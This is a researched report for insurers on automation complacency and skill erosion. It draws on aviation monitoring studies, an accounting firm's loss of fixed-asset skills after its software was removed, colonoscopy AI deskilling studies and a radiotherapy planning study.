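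Preventing accidents depends on avoiding larger errors, and the evidence that automation causes them is weaker. In *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, Puentes compared voluntary reports of unstable hand-flown approaches from crews of older and more automated aircraft and found no significant difference. Voluntary reports are a weak measure because a pilot has to notice the problem and choose to report it. Still, we would expect this result if most lost precision never led to an incident.

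Insurers should worry more than airlines about small losses of precision. A pilot who drifts 100 feet too low can climb back, but an underwriter who has become slightly too generous towards diabetic applicants repeats the error in each file, and the losses add up. Her manager cannot discover this by asking her. The 30 pilots who fell below the licence standard believed they had kept a high degree of skill.

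### Why people stop checking reliable systems

Research on monitoring began during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on patrol missed more submarines as their watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps and pressing a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Researchers have since seen similar declines in detection among people who watch for cyber intrusions or supervise industrial processes.

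Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from this line of research. It doesn't apply well to an adjuster working through separate files, because Mackworth's signal lasted only a moment, while a claim stays on the screen until she deals with it.

A later set of experiments resembles an insurance adjuster's work much more closely. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer and manage fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. An automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and the participants had to catch any it missed. An adjuster has much the same task when she handles her own files while a fraud score flags suspicious ones, because she is supposed to catch the frauds that score low.

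The researchers varied the proportion of malfunctions the routine caught. For some participants it stayed the same, either high or low, throughout four half-hour sessions. For others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the participants with steady automation were substantially worse than the others at catching what it missed. When people had only the monitoring to do, without the steering and fuel tasks, they caught failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

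The two results together suggest that people ration their attention. Someone with three tasks gives most of it to the ones that won't get done otherwise. If the automation behaves the same way for long enough, she learns nothing new by checking it, so she checks it less. She has more reason to keep checking automation that changes every ten minutes. Consistency mattered even when the automation was poor, so an insurer with a mediocre fraud model can't assume that its adjusters are watching it closely.

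This explains why experience does not reliably prevent complacency. With each month that the software gets things right, an adjuster learns that she can safely look elsewhere, and a veteran has had more such months than a beginner. In their 2010 research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They reached a similar conclusion about automation bias, which training and instructions had failed to prevent. Adjusters who are told to check every file also have to keep up with a daily queue, where everybody notices delays.

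However, checking less is sometimes the right decision, and an adjuster is complacent only if she checks less than the likely losses justify. Suppose the software makes a mistake in one claim in a hundred and each mistake costs the insurer £2,000. A careful check takes 15 minutes, costs £10 of an adjuster's time and catches half of the mistakes. On average, each check saves £10 (0.01 × 0.5 × £2,000), so the insurer breaks even. If the error rate drops to one in two hundred, each check saves only £5, so skipping it saves the insurer money.

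But this calculation leaves out the practice adjusters get from checking claims, which they will need when the software fails. It also ignores that the error rate may rise, because people who submit false claims can learn which ones nobody reads. If an insurer lets each adjuster decide when checking is worthwhile, it will get fewer checks than it needs, since neither consideration affects the adjuster's own queue.

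The condition in which people only monitored suggests that insurers could assign some staff solely to check the software's decisions. Mackworth's volunteers also had a single task, and they did get worse, so the checking sessions should probably be short. The laboratory result may also be too encouraging because a malfunction in the simulation was an abnormal reading that anyone could recognise once they looked at it. An adjuster can look at a forged invoice and see nothing wrong, so she needs skill as well as attention.

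### Aviation's remedy

Aviation regulators have long set limits on lapses in pilots' practice. According to Casner and colleagues, American pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in clear weather by looking outside. The limit is six months for flying on instruments, which demands more thought. An insurer could set similar limits, such as a maximum number of months an underwriter can go without deciding a full medical file unaided.

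Such rules identify pilots who have stopped flying, but not those who fly every week on autopilot. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when conditions were suitable, because its analysis of flight data had identified an increase in manual handling errors. The alert was advisory, so airlines could decide how often their pilots should practise.

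How pilots practise also matters. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the 747 simulator said that they sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on, so they moved the controls themselves but followed cues on the display. Casner and colleagues thought that this probably does too little to keep a pilot's instrument reading sharp. Similarly, an underwriter who assesses a file by hand with the software's recommendation already on her screen gets little practice at judging the risk herself. Bainbridge's remedy of regular manual work therefore depends on hiding the recommendation until she has decided.

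Haslbeck and Hörmann recommend training in manual skills and schedules that move long-haul pilots more often to short routes, where they land more frequently. A similar schedule at an insurer would return specialists in difficult cases to ordinary files for part of the month. Casner and colleagues suggest practising navigation and diagnosis more often, in flight, in refresher courses or on computer-based simulators. They also consider asking pilots to monitor the automation more actively, but doubt that people can get much better at it.

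The evidence that regular practice preserves manual flying skill is suggestive at best. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 57 Airbus pilots at opposite ends of the range of practice and training, and found that this difference significantly affected how they flew. But airlines had not assigned the pilots to those levels at random. In the 747 study, pilots who reported more recent hand-flying practice did not perform measurably better in most phases of flight, although a sample of 16 could easily miss a real benefit.

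Tatel offers some support from a wider range of tasks. In studies where people had occasional chances to perform a skill during the gap, their accuracy declined more slowly by 0.06 standard deviations a month, a large difference given that the average decline was 0.08. The effect was not statistically clear when researchers measured speed, or speed and accuracy together, and all the tasks had a physical component. Even so, it suggests that a little practice may preserve much of a skill, which would make the hold-out samples that life insurers already use to check their software more valuable than their managers realise.

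Insurers could test more cheaply than airlines whether regular practice without automation preserves skill. A life insurer with 60 underwriters could pick 30 at random to decide five ordinary files a week without the software, while the other 30 work as usual. After a year, it could give both groups the same old files, some containing software errors, and count how many errors each group caught and corrected. The insurer would also have to test everyone at the start to distinguish skills that had faded from those the underwriters never had.

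## An accounting firm that could no longer do a task its software had done

No insurer appears to have published a trial like that. The nearest thing is an accident at an accounting firm. The firm let software handle one of its harder tasks for seven years, removed the software, and then discovered that its accountants could no longer do the task. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs what happened. The accountants' work resembles underwriting much more than flying does. They worked at desks, applied written rules to clients' files, had days rather than seconds to think, and were legally responsible for the results.

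### Seven years with the software

The researchers call the firm AccComp and also use invented names for its staff and software. AccComp is an international company based in Northern Europe, with nearly 1,000 employees and annual revenue of about €130 million. One of its units does the accounts of other companies, including energy companies that own a lot of expensive equipment. Accountants class such equipment, along with buildings and vehicles, as fixed assets. They spread the cost of each asset over the years the company uses it, and call the amount they write off each year depreciation.

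The work is difficult because a company's accounts and its tax return may use different amounts. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000, writes off €10,000 in its accounts in the first year and claims €25,000 on its tax return. The accountant has to record the €15,000 difference and track it in later years. If she forgets, the mismatch can build up over several years until it is hard to trace. The law changes often and gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mainly by doing it.

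In 2008 AccComp bought a program, FAMSyst, that did most of this. An accountant entered each asset's price and a depreciation method, and FAMSyst calculated the depreciation, dealt with the differences and produced a report laid out like the tax office's form. It also suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask. The supplier updated it whenever the law changed. UQ Business School's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024) points out that FAMSyst followed programmed rules and did not use machine learning.

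FAMSyst worked so well that the tax office, which had routinely sent queries, almost stopped sending them, and the accountants began to submit the program's reports without examining them. When a query did arrive, an accountant called Mary pasted in the answer the program suggested. Yet she and her colleagues were still responsible for the figures. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, notes that misreporting can mean a higher tax bill for the company and, in extreme cases, prison for the accountant.

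In 2015 senior managers decided to move all the accounting onto one system. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The managers had not understood how much FAMSyst did, and the accountants could not tell them because they did not know about some of the steps. One accountant recalled that the new package left out something described as a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that allocated the differences between tax and accounting depreciation. According to the 2018 paper, nobody allocated them for two years.

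Clients and the tax agency began to ask why the balance sheets did not match. One client wanted to know how it could trust AccComp's figures at all. AccComp had to hire consultants from the supplier whose program it had just abandoned, and they traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports.

### What the interviews can establish

The researchers found the case by chance. In November 2016 they were interviewing AccComp's staff about automation in general when three experienced accountants said they were struggling with fixed assets. The researchers went back in 2017 and 2020. In all they held 25 interviews with 16 people, of whom 13 worked at AccComp, two at the software supplier and one at the national association of accounting firms.

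Only four of these people had lost the skill themselves. Nobody tested them before FAMSyst arrived or after it left, so the size of the loss is unknown, and the story depends on what people remembered years later. The accountants also wanted the automation back, which gave them a reason to stress how badly they managed without it. But the balance sheets did contain errors, and people outside the firm noticed them. The case is good evidence that the team could not do the work in 2015, but weaker evidence of how that happened.

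The researchers' term "skill erosion" also covers several different losses. Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years, had known the work well but forgotten much of it, which is skill decay. Two of her colleagues had joined the department at around the time FAMSyst arrived, and the 2018 paper reports that one accountant had never done the task without the software, so she had never acquired the skill. AccComp also lost the accountant it had made responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others. That person disliked the decision to drop FAMSyst and soon left.

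FAMSyst never failed, so the case shows that people lost the ability to do a task, but not whether they would have caught a mistake by the software. They probably would have missed one in the allocation of differences, since they did not know that the program did this.

### How reliance feeds itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a causal-loop diagram. Arrows connect things that influence one another, and a sign on each arrow shows whether more of one means more or less of the next. If the arrows form a loop, a change can feed back and grow. The researchers borrowed the basic pattern from the management writer Peter Senge, who called it "shifting the burden". For example, a tired person might drink coffee instead of sleeping better. Coffee works at once, so the person puts off fixing their sleep and comes to need more coffee.

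At AccComp the burden was the tedious work on fixed assets. An accountant can lighten it slowly, by getting better at the work, or immediately, by leaving it to the software. As the software keeps getting things right, she becomes complacent, much as the volunteers in Parasuraman's laboratory did within about 20 minutes. The researchers found that complacency weakened three habits:

- **Awareness of the activity.** FAMSyst had a help function that showed how it reached each figure, but the accountants rarely opened it.
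- **Upkeep of competence.** Amy, one of the newer accountants, often stopped listening in training sessions on changes to the law, because the software would take care of them.
- **Checking of outputs.** The accountants sent the reports to the tax agency as they came out of the program.

When these habits lapse, the accountant becomes less skilled. The task would then be harder for her to do by hand, so she has more reason to leave it to the software, and the habits weaken further.

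A second vicious circle involves the managers. The software saves time and improves the unit's performance, so its managers see no reason to spend money on maintaining the accountants' skills. AccComp required only one accountant to attend outside courses, merely encouraged the rest to do so, and had nobody assess what they knew.

The diagram contains no quantities, so a manager cannot use it to predict how quickly skill will fall. The interviews also do not prove that AccComp went through the cycle more than once. The accountants might have stopped paying attention in the first few months and then forgotten the work because they no longer did it. If reliance leads to more reliance, a firm gains a lot by stepping in early, whereas regular practice should help against ordinary forgetting whenever the practice begins. The researchers also showed the model to four people at two other accounting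 firms, who recognised the problem and found the explanation convincing. Their response makes the explanation plausible, but they had read a summary of the theory first.

### Why neither staff nor managers noticed

FAMSyst's reports were correct whether or not the person who submitted them understood them. The tax office had few questions, the auditors did not complain and the work took less time. These were signs that the accountants and the software together were doing well, but they did not measure how well the accountants would do without the software. Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, said the system was in a way "too perfect" in an interview with Athow (2025), in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating*.

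The help function may have made matters worse. The researchers think the accountants felt safe relying on the program without reading its explanations because they knew they could look one up if they needed it. John, their team leader, said afterwards that they should have used the help function more. Many fraud models now come with written reasons for each score. An insurer should find out how often its adjusters read those reasons before counting them as human oversight.

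The accountants could not easily have noticed the loss themselves. People usually discover they have forgotten how to do something when they try it, and the accountants had not needed to try for seven years. Outsiders eventually pointed out the problem, because the figures on a balance sheet have to agree with one another and a tax agency has its own reasons to check them.

### The same loop in an underwriting team

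At a hypothetical insurer, ten underwriters cover restaurants and small shops against fire. Owners often state a rebuilding cost that is years out of date, so the underwriters do the dull work of looking up current building costs and correcting the figure before they set the premium. The insurer buys software that reads the application, corrects the figure and proposes a premium.

The premiums look sensible, and brokers get their quotes in an hour instead of a week. After a year the underwriters no longer open the page showing how the software calculated its figure. They skip the quarterly briefing on building costs and approve premiums without looking at the surveyor's report. New recruits never learn that owners' figures need correcting. Then the firm receives an application for a restaurant in a converted mill, and the software cannot handle it. An underwriter who would once have priced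 it in an hour needs most of a day, so the team asks the supplier to extend the software to mills, which completes one turn of the loop. Meanwhile the manager sees that each underwriter is completing more files and cancels the briefing, since hardly anyone attends.

Two years later the insurer merges with another and moves the team to a shared system, which uses the owner's figure unchanged. Every premium is now slightly too low. At AccComp, clients and a tax agency complained, but a customer who pays too little for insurance has no reason to complain, and no agency checks each premium. The insurer may learn of the missing step only when several large fires cost more than expected.

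### What accounting researchers had predicted

The accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton had foreseen something like this in 1998. Their theory of technology dominance consists of eight propositions about professionals who work with software that offers expert advice. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) restates and expands them.

Four of the propositions predict when people will rely on such software. Beginners rely on it more than colleagues with somewhat more experience. Experienced people rely on it when the task is complex, they know the software well and it seems to reason as they do. Two more predict that experts will make better decisions with the software, but that the less a user knows, the greater the risk of a bad decision. A novice may enter the wrong information and cannot tell whether the answer is reasonable.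 The last two predict that, in the long run, users will lose skill and the profession's knowledge will stop growing.

Because Sue was an expert, the original theory predicts that her decisions with FAMSyst would be good, and the tax reports were good. The 2022 version adds that an expert has to keep taking part in the decisions, and that experts who can leave decisions to the software will gradually stop taking part. This fits AccComp closely, but the fit is not independent confirmation because the theorists had already read about AccComp and cite it in support.

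Sutton and colleagues admit that the proposition about whole professions is the hardest to test. In insurance, it would apply to the underwriting manual. Underwriters revise a rule after seeing it fail on real files, and if software handles those files, fewer people can see the failures.

The evidence for the loss of individual skill is better. In a 2008 experiment by McCall and colleagues, which Sutton and colleagues summarise, some management accountants learned a subject with a searchable computer system and others with printed materials. The computer group did better while it had the system. Several weeks later, when both groups worked without any materials, the computer group remembered significantly less and performed worse.

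Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, looked at a much longer period. They asked auditors from three international firms to list the main business risks in an industry they knew, without their firm's software. The auditors had about six years' experience on average, according to Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2018), in *Can Knowledge Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?*. Auditors whose software normally gave them little guidance listed more of the relevant risks. But the firms may have hired and trained people differently, so the software may not explain the whole gap.

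Arnold and colleagues also describe a 2012 study by Stuart and Prawitt that compared auditors from a firm with highly formalised procedures with auditors from a less formalised one. The two groups did equally well on two simple tasks, but auditors from the more formalised firm did significantly worse on two complex ones. An insurer that tests its underwriters only on easy files could therefore miss a loss of skill.

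Asking the staff would not settle the matter either. In research by Dowling and Leech at a large audit firm, junior auditors thought they were better than their predecessors because they finished tasks so easily with the firm's software. More experienced colleagues doubted that the juniors could do the work without it. Experiments with tax software point to a similar gap, as certain prompts led beginners to make worse decisions, while experienced staff took the prompts into account without overreacting.

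Better design may reduce the problem. Arnold and colleagues had 67 novice accounting professionals work through six re-enacted client cases in three days, all using an advisory program. The program came in four versions, in which the screens were either generic or arranged the way experts organise the subject, and explanations appeared either automatically or only on request. Both the expert layout and the automatic explanations brought the novices' understanding of how the subject fits together closer to that of experts. This suggests that FAMSyst's explanations might have helped more if the accountants had not had to ask for them. However, everyone in the experiment used the program, so we cannot tell from it whether novices learn as much this way as they would by doing the cases unaided. Users may also read explanations while they are new, as they were during the three-day course, but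 stop after a few years.

### Relearning the task

AccComp's accountants started with old client records, which they could still open in an offline version of FAMSyst. They copied the software's forms into spreadsheets and worked backwards from the figures to the rules that had produced them. This solved the simpler cases. For others, they studied the program's manual and the tax regulations, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law. The firm ran workshops on example cases and sent the accountants on courses at the chamber of commerce, and this time attendance was compulsory. They also wrote their own manuals. For the hardest cases, AccComp kept paying the software supplier's consultants.

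Interviews indicated that the accountants' skills were clearly improving by the middle of 2017, about two years after the change of system, but no one tested them. The firm had paid for consultants and courses, put in many hours of extra work and lost some of its clients' trust. The researchers give no overall figure for this. John called the period "really excruciating". Sue, who had mainly done general accounting, now spent most of her time on fixed assets, which she disliked.

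AccComp had several advantages that an insurer might lack. The head of the unit was highly proficient in fixed-asset accounting, and the supplier was still in business and willing to help. The program applied fixed rules, so people could work out its logic from its results and check their conclusions against a published tax code. An insurer that had lost its knowledge of staged crashes could not recover it this way, because people cannot work out a rule from a fraud score and no statute describes what a staged crash looks like.

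### Whether the automation was worth having

The accounting manager still favoured automation. In the 2018 paper he says that "automation is the way to go" because profit margins in outsourced accounting are so thin and working on fixed assets by hand takes so much time. He also saw the upheaval as a useful return to basics and said he could never undervalue know-how. His accountants had pleaded for the automatic functions to be restored. Their managers at first refused, arguing that the knowledge should belong to the accountants rather than to a computer system, but later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again.

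He may well have been right. AccComp got seven years of accurate reports and saved a great deal of time, then had about two bad years. Nobody has calculated whether the benefits outweighed the damage. The firm could also have avoided much of the damage without giving up the software. If it had run both systems for one tax year before switching FAMSyst off, the missing allocations would probably have shown up as a difference between the two sets of figures.

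Rinta-Kahila and colleagues consider the loss of a skill a problem when people remain accountable for a task they no longer understand. They do not argue that people should preserve every skill. Few drivers with automatic gearboxes need to change gear by hand, and keeping up an obsolete skill takes time that people could spend learning something useful. By their standard, an underwriter can safely forget how to look up a premium in a printed table. But if she has to approve a price and defend it to the customer, she still needs to know why the software charges one restaurant twice as much as another, even if the software sets better prices than she could.

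Penttinen told Athow that he finds it hard to say which skills a company can safely let go, partly because a skill that seems redundant today may be needed again when circumstances change. He also doubts that people can do the more analytical work that automation is supposed to free them for if they never deal with the details. He suggests that companies ask how likely they are to lose a tool, either suddenly or through a strategic decision of their own. His colleague Joona Ruissalo recommends regular workshops on unusual cases, practice without the automation, and audits in which employees have to justify what the software produced. Neither has yet offered evidence that these measures work. But when the head of the unit at AccComp finally asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report, and audits would at least have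 revealed that problem earlier.

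## Doctors and programmers: skill under AI assistance

AccComp never tested its accountants, so nobody knows how much skill they lost. Better records exist in medicine. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, and many clinics record how often they find an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Researchers can compare the doctors' results before and after a clinic installs software that marks suspected growths on the screen. The software's role is roughly that of a fraud score in insurance claims, and the doctor, like the adjuster, is supposed to notice what it misses.

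### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, made this comparison at four Polish clinics that installed detection software in late 2021. Because the clinics were taking part in a trial of AI, the software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

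The researchers compared examinations done without the software in roughly the three months before it arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. Before the software was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without the software, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. At the old rate, they would have found one in about 184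 of the later patients. If the two groups of patients were alike, roughly 39 people had a growth that the doctors missed but would have caught a few months earlier.

Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, said the result surprised him and suspected that overreliance on AI was partly to blame. Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* quoted Omer Ahmad of University College London, who had no part in the study, as calling it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling in medicine.

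### Other explanations for the fall

The later group of patients had more men than the earlier one (45% against 38%), which should have raised the detection rate, but it was also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the software arrived. They could not adjust well for why patients came in, because they did not know the reason for 37% of them.

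Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which further complicates the comparison between the two periods. The clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382, including those with AI, in the second. The extra patients may have been healthier in ways that age and sex do not capture, and the doctors may have hurried.

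The study has no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the tube out, so nobody can check whether the doctors hurried. Even with that figure, the cause might be unclear. The doctors could have sped up because the waiting room was full, which would not be the software's fault, or because they had grown used to its help and become complacent.

With only 19 doctors, a few can also move the average a long way. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall fall. The fourteen men's rate fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%, which is not statistically significant on its own. Budzyń and colleagues say the effect may be stronger among women but call for more research before drawing conclusions about the cause. Rates fell furthest at the two clinics where they started highest. Some of that is probably regression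 to the mean, since a clinic that had an unusually good autumn would tend to drop back anyway. But regression to the mean is a better explanation for the differences between clinics than for the fall at all four.

Critics also point to the secondary outcomes. Neither the average number of adenomas found per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes as hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss. The overall average is weak support for this objection, because it fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate. The drop missed statistical significance (p = 0.071) because the number varies so much between patients. The critics have a better case with advanced adenomas, the growths that matter most, since doctors found 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. But advanced adenomas are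 rare, and the confidence interval includes a change of almost half in either direction.

Budzyń and colleagues had answered some of this in the paper. They argued that the extra men and a rise in sedation would normally push detection up, and said they had kept the study period short to keep the doctors' skills from drifting for other reasons. In December 2025 the journal printed several letters about the study and a reply from three of the researchers, who called the work hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials to establish whether the effect is real. Their reply did not address the patient mix or the withdrawal times.

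### Lost skill or lost attention

The researchers argue that doctors this experienced are unlikely to change much in a few months. If so, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. It would be odd if using the software made them lose an ability they had built up over 28 years, especially as they kept using that ability on days when the software was off.

The doctors may have kept the ability and used it less. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the software was on, and another in which people reading breast scans detected less when they expected a computer to help. A doctor used to waiting for the software to draw a box around each polyp may still be partly waiting for it when the software is off. This is automation complacency carried over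 to unaided work, and it can appear much faster than skill decay.

A letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), printed under the same title as the study, interprets the findings more favourably. When a tool reliably does part of a job, they argue, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other things, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the software is unavailable or wrong. The Polish data cannot show whether the doctors put their attention to better use.

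A later trial is consistent with a temporary lapse. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, judged by eye rather than in a laboratory.

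| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when the trial began, found more polyps with the software. After the software was removed, neither group differed significantly from its own starting point once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

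Pedersen and colleagues think both studies may be right. The Polish doctors alternated between assisted and unassisted days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software altogether. The harm may therefore fade once doctors stop using the software.

The trial does not rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Those doctors also got no measurable benefit from the software, and people who pay little attention to a tool have little reason to become dependent on it. Some of the inexperienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. These doctors had also been practising for many months by then, and without a comparison group we cannot tell whether they would have improved more if they had never used the software.

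Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall after their hospital introduced AI, and the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. A commentary on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, so the software may not explain these results.

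The evidence from colonoscopy is therefore mixed, and differences between patients could still explain the Polish result. But it suggests that insurers could miss a loss of skill if they measured performance only after introducing the software. With the software on, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 22.4% when they worked unaided in the same months. A manager who looked only at those months would conclude that the software helped. Before the software arrived, however, the rate was 28.4%, although the difference between that and 25.3% was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have overstated the value of AI because doctors in the comparison group used it the rest of the time, and so may have performed worse without it.

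A life insurer's hold-out sample has the same weakness, because the underwriters who decide those files spend the rest of the week approving the software's decisions. If they bring that habit to the hold-out files, the software will look better than it is. For a fair comparison, the insurer needs to know how its underwriters performed before it bought the software, which it can't measure afterwards.

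The remedy may also depend on which explanation is correct. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well people do with and without it. If the problem is a habit of waiting for the software, a full week of unaided files might restore an underwriter's attention better than one unaided file a day, though nobody appears to have compared the two.

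### Learning with an assistant from the start

The Polish doctors learned their trade before the software existed, but a beginner who has an AI assistant from the first day may never learn it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers learning a new tool with or without an AI assistant, and found that some ways of using the assistant preserved learning better than others. The tool was new to all of them, so forgetting cannot explain these differences. Programmers can also learn from mistakes quickly, because faulty code often fails within seconds of running, while an underwriting trainee who accepts a bad risk gets no such immediate warning.

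*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) describes a similar pattern among chess players. Riedl and Bogert followed players who could get feedback from a chess program, and whether the players improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to use it. In an insurance office, one trainee might ask the assistant for a risk class and copy it into the file, while another might ask why it matters that an applicant stopped taking a medicine, and then choose the class herself. Both would close the file on time, but only the second would have practised judging the risk.

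Beginners can also learn the wrong thing. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) use the term mis-skilling for a flawed ability that passes for real learning. They cite an experiment in which medical students read misleading explanations written by AI. The students' diagnoses became less accurate than with no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched their accuracy. A new adjuster could likewise learn a false rule, such as that honest witnesses never change their account of a crash, if her AI assistant kept giving it as a reason for suspicion. She would be harder to correct than a colleague who knew he lacked the skill.

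Tsim and colleagues also mention a junior doctor whose AI-written note was flawless but who struggled to explain its reasoning. This is a single anecdote, but it closely resembles the case of the AccComp accountant who could say only that the numbers came from the FAMSyst report.

De Jong notes that experiments have reduced overreliance by making users commit to a judgement before they see the software's answer, or by adding a step for reflection. In one experiment, the benefit went mainly to people who already enjoy thinking hard. Almost all of this research took place in single sessions, so it doesn't measure whether people keep a skill for a year. De Jong also says people might learn to click through the prompts, or come to depend on them and question an answer only when reminded. If an insurer asked staff for their own view on every file, their answers would probably get shorter over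 time.

The experiments on students and office workers do not settle much either. In one well-known study, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats as suggestive at most, 54 people wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or unaided. After the first session, 83% of those who had used the language model could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. Other researchers have since reported problems with the analysis. People who cannot remember sentences a machine wrote for them have also not necessarily become worse at writing. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that the early studies of AI do not establish a lasting decline after people lose the assistance.

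Older tools give some reason for optimism. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that pupils who used calculators got better at arithmetic and problem solving. But a calculator leaves the pupil to decide what to calculate, while a language model can make that decision too. Similarly, an underwriter still has to judge the risk when software looks up the cost of rebuilding a restaurant, but not when it proposes the premium. Whether this difference affects skill in the long run is still a guess.

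Little is known about deskilling partly because the people who build AI have hardly studied it. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none about deskilling. Their search did not cover the medical and psychological journals, where most of the research on the subject appears.

### A year in radiotherapy

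The study that involves judgement most like an underwriter's is a qualitative one from cancer care. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year at a North American hospital system whose radiotherapy teams had started using an AI planning system. A radiotherapy plan has to deliver enough radiation to kill a tumour while sparing the healthy organs around it. The system drafted a plan, and the clinicians reviewed and adjusted it. The researchers worked with 42 people, including 15 radiation oncologists and 12 medical physicists, and held 24 interviews, 5 workshops and 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

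With the system, planning became 15% faster, the plans improved and the clinicians felt more confident. After a few months, some of them began to worry about their own role. One specialist said, "My intuition is rusting", and admitted to approving plans too quickly. Another accepted suggestions without knowing why the system had made them. Ehsan and colleagues call such effects asymptomatic because they did not appear in the hospital's performance figures. The researchers report that the clinicians' manual skills later atrophied.

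This finding rests on what people said and did in front of researchers. It does not show how many of the clinicians had got worse at planning, or how much worse they would have been without the system, and there was no comparison group that carried on without AI. Many of the clinicians also thought AI had come to sideline or replace them, which may have made them quick to notice harm. The accountants at AccComp had the opposite motive, since they wanted their software back, but they told a similar story, which makes both accounts a little more believable.

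The details still matter to an insurer because radiotherapy planning has no single right answer. Ehsan and colleagues note that five different plans for one patient may all be valid. An endoscopist who misses a polyp has made a clear error, but a planner who accepts a slightly worse plan than she would have drawn up herself has not. The same is true of an underwriter who accepts a premium that is a little too low. Staff may be the first to notice that they have stopped thinking, so an insurer that wants to hear about it has to make it safe for them to say so.

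The hospital also tried a remedy. When staff asked for help in judging the system's suggestions, the researchers added a display showing which colleagues had changed a plan, what they had changed, when and why. Only clinicians could see these records, so that managers could not use them to monitor staff. Ehsan and colleagues report that the display helped people to stay critical of the software. A similar display would suit an underwriting team, because a trainee learns more from a note such as "moved down a class because she stopped her tablets in March" than from an override with no explanation. It would help only while someone on the team could still judge cases well enough to give reasons.

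### From polyps to false claims

Endoscopists and adjusters both search many ordinary cases for a few unusual ones, and both now have software that flags some of them. The colonoscopy studies are therefore reasonable evidence that adjusters may look less carefully at claims the software has not flagged. They are weaker evidence on whether adjusters forget what a staged crash looks like, because neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study clearly separated attention from skill.

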